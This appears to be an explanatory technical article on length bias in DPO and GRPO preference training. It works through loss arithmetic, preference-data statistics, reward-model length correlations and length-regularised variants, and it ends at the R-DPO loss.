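# Length bias and overlong-response penalties in DPO and GRPO training of language models

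## How DPO and GRPO score a response, and what counts as length bias

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. DPO uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one. GRPO uses groups of scored responses that the model writes during training. Under both methods, responses often get longer during training, and only part of the added length makes them better. Length bias is pressure toward longer or shorter responses that comes from the labels, the reward or the loss rather than from what the task needs.

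*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) places DPO among the methods that learn from subjective human judgments, and GRPO among those that learn from answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This division reflects how people use the two algorithms more than their limits, because GRPO can also use scores from a model trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer.

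### Tokens and the end of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which closes the response. Generation stops when the model produces that token or exhausts its budget (Liu, Chen et al., 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). The budget is the maximum generation length, which engineers set before training. A response that reaches this limit first is a truncated response, and it usually breaks off before any final answer.

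Caps on response length vary widely. The company DeepSeek allowed 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it allowed 32,768 and then 65,536.

Below the cap, a response's length depends on the probability that the model generates an end-of-sequence token, which it recomputes at every position. If that probability were always 1 in 500, responses would average 500 tokens; at 1 in 1,000, they would average 1,000. Small changes in this probability can therefore change response lengths substantially.

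Both training methods also need the probability of a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The response length $|y|$ is measured in tokens and includes any visible reasoning.

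### The DPO loss

DPO trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a response that a labeller preferred and one that the labeller rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the training library TRL, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen completion is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Real pairs more often contain two full answers to a user's question. The label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not the reason.

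An older procedure used such pairs in two stages. Engineers first trained a separate reward model to predict people's choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. For any reward function $r$, the model $\pi$ that best solves the penalised problem satisfies

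$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains is a difference of log-probabilities, and a language model can compute those itself. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, which is easiest to read in two lines:

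$$h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model before DPO. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the reference.

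The implicit reward of a response, $h(y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of the response and the reference model's. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are both 0, and the loss on the pair is about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred response $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely as it was, and the rejected response 148 times less likely. The implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.31. A factor of 148 is a change of roughly 5 percent per token over a response of 100 tokens, but only 1 percent per token over 500 tokens. DPO's sensitivity to length begins with this difference. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the same margin would require twice the shift in log-probability, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further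 from the reference model.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the update is largest on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it can also fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. According to Hugging Face, training typically widens the margin more by lowering the probability of rejected responses than by raising that of preferred ones.

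### GRPO, step by step

GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does not use that second network. Instead, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

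At each GRPO training step, the current model writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1$ to $y_G$, for each prompt $x$. DeepSeek used 64 responses per prompt in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Because the model writes its own training data, a change in its response length at one step affects the data for the next. DPO is usually trained offline on a fixed set of response pairs, so changes in the model's response length don't affect its training data.

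Next, each response receives a reward $r_i$. DeepSeek's original version of GRPO took the reward from a trained reward model. Later recipes for training reasoning models mostly use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by a fixed rule. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the submission against a set of tests. Some recipes give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 and −1. Leaving the cap aside, the reward does not depend on length, so a correct answer of 300 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer of 30,000.

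The third step, group normalisation, turns rewards into advantages, using the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $s_r$ of the group's $G$ rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Every token of response $y_i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, whether it is part of the reasoning or padding. In a group of eight responses with two correct, rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because the normalisation removes both the offset and the scale. The choice between these reward scales matters once a recipe adds a length penalty to the reward. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

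Last comes the update, in which the model's parameters change so as to increase this objective, an average of one term $J_i$ for each response:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of response $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Raising the ratio increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases the objective when the advantage is negative. Clipping limits these gains. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when it was sampled, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.60 for a positive advantage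 or falls below 0.40 for a negative one. Clipping matters when engineers reuse one batch of responses for several updates. It has no effect with a single update per batch, which is the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Many reasoning recipes, including DAPO, omit it. The factor $1/|y_i|$ divides each response's sum by its length, so a token in a long response counts for less than a token in a short one.

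Wang and colleagues write the DPO and GRPO updates in the same form, as a sum over tokens in which each token has a coefficient that sets how much training raises or lowers that token's probability. Length can affect training through this coefficient, or earlier, when a person or an automated scorer judges one response better than another.

### What counts as length bias

Training has a length bias if it favours one of two responses to the same prompt that differ only in length and serve the user equally well. The bias can favour the longer or the shorter response. Because length bias is a property of the training signal, a single long answer cannot prove or refute it.

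"Equally well" has a fairly firm meaning when a program can check the answer, but it is arguable for an open question, because the user may have wanted the extra detail. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) count it as bias when ratings reward eloquence and good formatting in a less helpful answer.

A rising length curve can have four sources, and they call for different remedies.

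The most familiar length bias is a preference for longer answers in the labels. Human or model labellers pick the longer answer somewhat more often than its content deserves, and training reproduces that preference. One simple remedy is to choose the data differently. When DeepSeek built the pairs for R1's helpfulness reward model, it kept the chosen and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset.

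A loss can weight long and short responses differently even when the labels favor neither. The factor $1/|y_i|$ does this, and Liu and colleagues call its effect "response-level length bias".

Longer responses aren't length bias when a problem needs more reasoning. If a model solves harder problems by trying a second approach and checking its work, a reward for correct answers will rightly lengthen its responses. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets the growth in its own training run as the model learning to use more thinking time. Liu and colleagues respond that some of this growth may come from the GRPO objective, and the length curve alone can't settle the dispute.

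Mean length also depends on the cap on response length. Suppose 95 responses out of 100 take 1,000 tokens each, and the other five repeat themselves until they hit a cap of 20,480. The mean is 1,974 tokens, nearly double the typical response. Lowering the cap to 8,192 reduces the mean to about 1,360, though the model hasn't changed. A cap can also cut off useful reasoning. DeepSeek doubled the cap partway through training R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, and reported a jump in both length and performance at that step. The gain in performance suggests that the old cap had been cutting off useful reasoning, and that the jump in length reflected both the higher cap and a real need for longer responses.

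### Two test cases

Suppose a proof needs 5,000 tokens. Early in training the model writes 1,500 tokens and fails; later it writes 5,000 and succeeds. Its responses have more than tripled in length, but there is no length bias, because every shorter attempt was worse. If responses are instead capped at 4,096 tokens, the full proof never fits and never earns a reward, so a short wrong attempt does at least as well. If the recipe also scores truncated responses below wrong ones, training pushes toward shorter responses for a reason unrelated to the mathematics, which is length bias by the definition even though response length would be falling.

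The other case is a 600-token response to a one-line question, such as what year the Berlin Wall fell. The date takes one sentence, and the rest is the history of the Cold War. If a labeller preferred this response because it looked thorough, the bias is in the labels. Under a verifiable reward, the long and short versions both score 1, so the reward doesn't favour the extra 550 or so tokens, and the loss is a possible cause. A reasoning model might use those tokens to double-check the date. They would count as needed only if the checking made its answers to such questions right more often.

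Mean response length doesn't show whether responses grew because the problems needed longer answers or because of the loss. Separate averages for correct and incorrect responses help. If incorrect responses grow and correct ones don't, the loss is a better explanation than a real need for length. The comparison should use the same prompts throughout, because a model that begins to solve harder problems adds long solutions to its correct responses, which raises their average length even if no single answer has grown.

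The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach the length cap. Hugging Face's trainer logs it, along with the mean length of responses that end in an end-of-sequence token. If the overall mean length rises while the mean for those finished responses stays flat, the growth is in responses that never finish. The trainer's standard metrics don't separate correct from incorrect responses, so anyone who wants that split has to add it.

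Accuracy at a fixed token budget comes closest to showing whether the extra tokens helped. An evaluator gives an early and a late version of the model the same token budget, counts each version's correct answers, and repeats the comparison at other budgets. On the proof, only the late version succeeds at 6,000 tokens, and neither does at 2,000. On the Berlin Wall question, both versions are right at 1,000 tokens, and the late one gains nothing from its longer answer. Small budgets put a model that gives its answer last at a disadvantage, since cutting it off at 50 tokens may remove an answer it could have given in five. Larger budgets therefore give fairer evidence that extra length didn't help.

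Much of the data used for DPO has no correct answers to count, so one can instead compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset with the lengths of the model's responses after training. If the model's responses are longer than even the preferred ones, imitation of the data can't fully explain their length.

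## Why DPO makes responses longer

In the usual explanation, if labellers tend to pick the longer of two answers, preferred responses will tend to be longer than rejected ones. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a model can fit these labels by shifting the probability of long texts as a group, regardless of quality. A model that gives long texts more probability then writes longer texts itself. Preferred responses are longer in many datasets, though not all, and the claim about sums follows from arithmetic. The step from higher probability to longer sampled text is the weakest part of the argument and needs its own evidence.

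### Length in preference data

In data that people labelled, preferred answers are often only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. Park and colleagues measured two standard datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, where people compared short summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a proportionally smaller gap in its human preference data, 956 characters against 940, with most pairs close to equal in length.

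*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports how often the longer of two answers was the preferred one in three datasets. If length and preference were unrelated, the figure would be 50 percent. It was 55.7 percent on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions; 59.6 percent on technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide the winner; and 63.1 percent on RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set in which a model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions.

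The length gap can be much wider when language models write or judge the pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the gap in its preference data before filtering. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The figure was 564 tokens for pairs made by "delta learning", which takes the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model without judging either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls length a "trivial shortcut" in its own pairs from Qwen and Gemma models, because a learner could often tell which response was preferred from length alone.

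In some preference datasets, the rejected responses are longer on average than the preferred ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that preferred responses in the Skywork-Preference dataset average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337. The gap is larger in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses synthetic pairs to update a model's factual knowledge. In its pairs for the reading-comprehension set QuALITY, the rejected response is longer at least 98 percent of the time, by an average factor of 2.2 to 3.5. Measuring the lengths of the pairs before DPO begins would show whether the labels could explain a model's longer responses.

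A gap in length is also not necessarily a bias, and removing it has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled.

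Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that annotators' votes alone can't determine how much of their preference for long answers is bias. They model each annotator as seeing an answer's true reward plus a personal bonus for some attribute, such as length. Adding a constant to the true reward of every long answer and subtracting it from every annotator's bonus leaves all predicted votes unchanged. The data would therefore be the same whether length has real value or all annotators overrate it. The votes do show how annotators differ from one another, but to set the bias they share, someone has to decide, independently of the data, how often the model should write long answers.

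### Reward models and automated judges

Researchers first studied length bias in the older two-stage procedure, which trains a separate reward model and then uses it to train the language model with PPO. When Singhal and colleagues ran this procedure with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

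"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. It sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. A rise within a bucket would mean the model had improved at that length. On WebGPT, only 2 percent of the total gain came from improvement within buckets, and the rest came from moving to longer ones. Improvement within buckets made up 27 percent of the gain on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

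Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that considered only length and gave the highest reward to answers near a target number of tokens. Automated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting models 56, 59 and 64 percent of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for models trained with the real reward models. The paper warns that the judges may favor longer answers, but that would not fully explain the result on WebGPT. There, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48 percent. Training for length evidently changed something besides length, perhaps how descriptive the answers were.

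The WebGPT labels favor the longer answer only 56 percent of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on individual training pairs and found that it barely changed on most of them. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. Length is easier to learn than the other reasons for a preference, so it influences the reward more than the labels alone would suggest. Balancing the data by length didn't reliably help. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack Exchange, it disappeared, and PPO with the new reward model produced 148-token answers that judges preferred to the 257-token answers produced with the original one.

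Some reward models from 2025 and later are biased against long responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model, built on DeBERTa, distinguished concise correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, yet it usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and apparently overcorrected.

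Raw correlations can hide this penalty, which shows up only in the controlled comparison. On a broad set of prompts, the reward from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those newer models, still rises with length (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for the DeBERTa model), presumably because better answers to ordinary questions are often longer. Across the five models, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. The models and prompts differ from those of 2023, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the link between reward and length does seem much weaker.

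New preference data can bring length bias back. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that T-Tech trained for its internal applications. When they added the company's own preference pairs to the reward model's training data and ran GRPO against that reward model, answers on the company's benchmark averaged 362 tokens instead of 286 and scored slightly lower. On a public benchmark, the two versions wrote answers of equal length. The researchers suspect that the reward model picked up superficial stylistic habits from the company's pairs.

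Judges that compare finished models can also favor longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a test of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rates GPT-4 assigned had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers. Some of that correlation may reflect real content. Rubrics have the same problem because they mostly list things an answer should include, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that such items carried 90.2 percent of the weight in one set of rubrics, and that answers that satisfied them tended to be longer.

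### A reward that adds up over tokens

Besides the general causes above, DPO has its own source of length bias in its implicit reward. This reward is based on the log of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the trained and reference models, which is a sum of per-token log-ratios. When most of these have the same sign, the reward's magnitude grows with the number of tokens.

Take a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Suppose training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01, so that each token in both responses becomes about 1 percent more likely. Then

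$$h(y_w) = 0.1 \times 400 \times 0.01 = 0.4, \qquad h(y_l) = 0.1 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.1$$

The margin is 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.554. The model has still learned nothing about quality, because the change affects every token in both the good and bad answers equally.

If every log-ratio falls by 0.01 instead, the implicit rewards become −0.4 and −0.1, the margin becomes −0.3, and the loss rises to about 0.854. Swapping the lengths, so that the short response is the preferred one, swaps the results too:

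| Pair | Loss if every log-ratio rises by 0.01 | Loss if every log-ratio falls by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred 400 tokens, rejected 100 | 0.554 | 0.854 |
| Preferred 100 tokens, rejected 400 | 0.854 | 0.554 |

The sum over tokens therefore does not by itself favor long responses. If long and short responses each won half the pairs in a dataset, either uniform shift would raise the average loss from 0.693 to 0.704, and the best shift would be zero. The direction of the best shift depends on the labels. If the long response wins 55.7 percent of the pairs, as on WebGPT, the best uniform shift is upward by about 0.0076 per token, which creates a margin of 0.23 between long and short responses. This lowers the average loss only slightly, to 0.687, but the model can do this without distinguishing the content of one answer from another's.

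*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists among DPO's known faults a tendency to make preferred responses less likely, so the downward shift matters in practice. When all log-ratios have drifted down, pairs won by the long response have a higher loss, and DPO gives more weight to pairs with a higher loss. In the example, a pair has a weight of 0.574 if the long response won and 0.426 if the short one won. The updates that make long responses more likely and short ones less likely therefore outweigh the opposite updates, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair. This pressure lasts only until the margins even out.

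*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that, on 1,000 random training pairs, the DPO loss was large when the preferred response was longer and small when it was shorter. The paper attributes models' verbosity to this imbalance. The measurement is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it doesn't by itself show that the imbalance caused the longer outputs.

When nearly all the preferred responses are the shorter ones, as in the QuALITY pairs, a model can lower its loss by making every response in the dataset less likely. This can damage the model, and it results from the same property of the loss that lengthens responses under other preference labels. *Style-Debiased DPO* cites earlier work showing that DPO can underestimate the preferred response's reward and collapse for reasons unrelated to content.

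### A proof of length sensitivity, and a gap in it

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue for something stronger: that DPO's objective itself favours long preferred responses. (Their correction, LD-DPO, belongs to the next section.) They write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the trained model's probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ for the reference model's. The loss on one pair is then

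$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{(K_2 X_1)^\beta}{(K_2 X_1)^\beta + (K_1 X_2)^\beta}$$

Differentiating with respect to each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_1} = -\frac{\beta (K_1 X_2)^\beta}{X_1\big[(K_2 X_1)^\beta + (K_1 X_2)^\beta\big]}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_2} = \frac{\beta (K_1 X_2)^\beta}{X_2\big[(K_2 X_1)^\beta + (K_1 X_2)^\beta\big]}$$

and almost everything cancels in the ratio of their sizes:

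$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_1}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_2}\right| = \frac{X_2}{X_1}$$

The loss is thus more sensitive to whichever response is less probable. A response's probability is a product of numbers below 1, so longer responses are usually less probable. When the preferred response is longer, $X_1$ is usually smaller than $X_2$, and Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly makes the preferred response more likely. When the rejected response is longer, they conclude that DPO mainly makes the rejected response less likely. They argue that this needn't make the short preferred response more likely, so the two cases don't offset each other and responses get longer.

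The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The optimiser changes the model's parameters and can't change $X_1$ and $X_2$ directly. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $X_1$ has to be multiplied by the rate at which $X_1$ changes with the parameters $\theta$, and that rate is $X_1 \nabla_\theta \log X_1$. The factor $X_1$ cancels the $1/X_1$ that drove the argument, and the same happens for $X_2$. What remains is

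$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(h(y_l) - h(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient that Ferrara and colleagues derive reduces to this formula when annotators have no bias, and both log-probabilities enter with the same weight. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.8, a 100-token response is about $10^{29}$ times as probable as a 400-token one. A real imbalance of that size would make training impossible.

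Length still affects the update, because a 400-token response contributes four times as many token terms as a 100-token one. If the terms all push the parameters in the same direction, the long response has about four times the effect of the short one. If they push in unrelated directions, the total grows only with the square root of the length, so the long response has about twice the effect. This length sensitivity is weaker than the one claimed in the proof, and it applies equally to long responses whose probability DPO pushes up and those whose probability it pushes down.

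Liu, Bai and colleagues also plot the trained model's log-probabilities for pairs of responses with different lengths. The difference in log-probability within a pair depends strongly on the difference in length, as it would for any language model. DPO's loss subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which depend on length in nearly the same way. Before training, this subtraction removes the effect completely.

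### From probable texts to longer samples

Even if DPO makes the long responses in its dataset more likely, it doesn't necessarily make the model's own answers to new prompts longer. The dataset responses are fixed texts that may not have come from the model.

DPO can make responses longer through its effect on the end-of-sequence token. In a preferred response of 400 tokens, the text continues at 399 positions and stops at one. Making the response more likely raises the probability of continuing at those 399 positions, partly by lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token there. If the rejected response stopped after 100 tokens, making it less likely also makes stopping there less likely, so both responses train the model to keep writing. When the long response is the rejected one, making it less likely can shift probability to a different word instead of to the end-of-sequence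 token, which is the asymmetry that Liu, Bai and colleagues have in mind. But the same update also makes the short preferred response more likely, including its end-of-sequence token, so the asymmetry can only be partial.

Park and colleagues were the first to study whether these small changes carry over to new text in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Helpful and Harmless and TL;DR data with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the dataset and longer than even the preferred answers, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. On the dialogue data with $\beta$ at 0.1, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked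 at that point, while length kept rising.

The mathematics of DPO suggests one reason why a slight preference for length in the labels can have such a large effect. Ferrara and colleagues show that if a reward contains a bonus $c$ for some attribute, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response with that attribute, relative to the same response without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$. Because $\beta$ is usually small, the exponent is larger than the bonus. Labellers who choose the longer of two equally good answers 55.7 percent of the time behave as if length carried a bonus of about 0.23. At $\beta = 0.5$, this bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.6, so a model that began by writing long and short answers equally often would write long ones 61 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 10 and the model would write long answers 91 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$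 the factor is nearly 100 and the share is 99 percent.

Those percentages describe the optimum, which a short training run may not reach, and they depend on treating length as a yes-or-no attribute. But they match the order that Park and colleagues found for $\beta$. They also show how a model's responses can be longer on average than the preferred responses, since only 55.7 percent of those were the longer of their pair. Ferrara and colleagues observed amplification directly in an experiment with an artificial attribute. They signed responses with names and simulated annotators whose average bias would lead them to choose the favoured kind of name about 73 percent of the time when answers were equally good. DPO raised the model's use of the favoured kind from 50 to 96 percent.

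Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call out-of-distribution bootstrapping. A DPO model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so if the model exploits length, its implicit reward must favor length on some texts. They found little or no relation between length and implicit reward on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in implicit reward on answers the trained model generated. They conclude that the preference for length emerges when the implicit reward extrapolates to texts unlike its training data, much as a separate reward model becomes unreliable on the unfamiliar texts produced during PPO.

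A model's own samples would show a relation of this kind even if training never encouraged length, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model tends to choose tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does. At each position, the log-ratio averaged over the model's own choices is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is never negative. The implicit reward of a sampled answer therefore tends to rise with every token. With an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token and $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token sample would have an implicit reward of about 0.2 and a 200-token sample about 0.4. Answers from the dataset come from other writers, so their average log-ratio can have either sign and their implicit reward need not rise with length. The doubled lengths were observed directly, but the 30 to 46 percent can't show what caused them.

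Drift from the reference model doesn't by itself explain the growth in length either. Park and colleagues also trained models with a length term in the loss. Some of these moved further from the reference model than an ordinary DPO model with $\beta = 0.5$, but their answers were the same length on average.

### Newer models, online training and a counterexample

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since it covers only one model size and two datasets. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six starting models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The "base" models in the table had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The lengths are average tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general instructions.

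| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | +8% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | +18% |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | +17% |

All six models gave longer answers after training, but none came near doubling their length. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of 80 questions, five of the six gave longer answers, while the Qwen2 instruct model's answers shrank from 359 tokens to 321. So the same training run could lengthen answers to one set of prompts and shorten answers to another.

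Ferrara and colleagues (2026) found that DPO still lengthened answers in models of both 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies the annotator behind each of 30,847 judgments. When they gave the loss a separate parameter for the annotators' preference for long answers, about half of the lengthening disappeared, with no drop in judged quality. This is some of the best evidence that the labels are a cause, because the correction targets the label bias and leaves the rest of DPO unchanged. The remaining half may come from biases that their measure of length missed, since it counted an answer as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the answer it was paired with. It may also come from real advantages of longer answers or from the objective.

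In iterative DPO, unlike ordinary DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model picks the better and worse ones, and the next round trains on those pairs. If the reward model favours length, each round can start from longer responses than the last. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a study in which this method improved responses but also made them more verbose. However, Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise long correct answers, and training with one of these could plausibly make responses shorter.

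Ordinary DPO can also shorten responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports two examples on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model, DPO cut the average answer from 1,254 tokens to 921, while the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10 to 39 percent. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, it cut the average from 580 to 533, and the win rate rose from 38 to 54 percent. On the same benchmark, answers from all three of Liu, Bai and colleagues' instruction-tuned models became longer, by 4 to 19 percent. The difference must therefore come from the starting models, the preference pairs or the training settings. The supervised fine-tuned model's answers were long and seldom won, so they may well have been longer than necessary. The preferred responses could be shorter than the answers it gave before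 DPO, in which case training on them would shorten its output.

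## Preference objectives that correct for length

DPO can lengthen responses because labellers pick long answers slightly too often and because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Length-regularised DPO corrects for the labellers' bias by penalising every token, while SimPO, LD-DPO and SamPO change how the token terms are summed. All four methods date from 2024 and keep DPO's preference pairs and logistic loss.

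### A price per token

Park and colleagues go back to the reinforcement learning problem from which DPO was derived and subtract a cost $\alpha$ for each token. The model should now maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is still the reward that explains the labellers' choices. DPO's derivation works for any reward function, so it also works for $r - \alpha|y|$. The best policy is

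$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The labellers never paid the cost, so the Bradley-Terry model must predict their choices from $r$ itself, and the term $\alpha|y|$ stays in. The loss of length-regularised DPO, or R-DPO, is therefore

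$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

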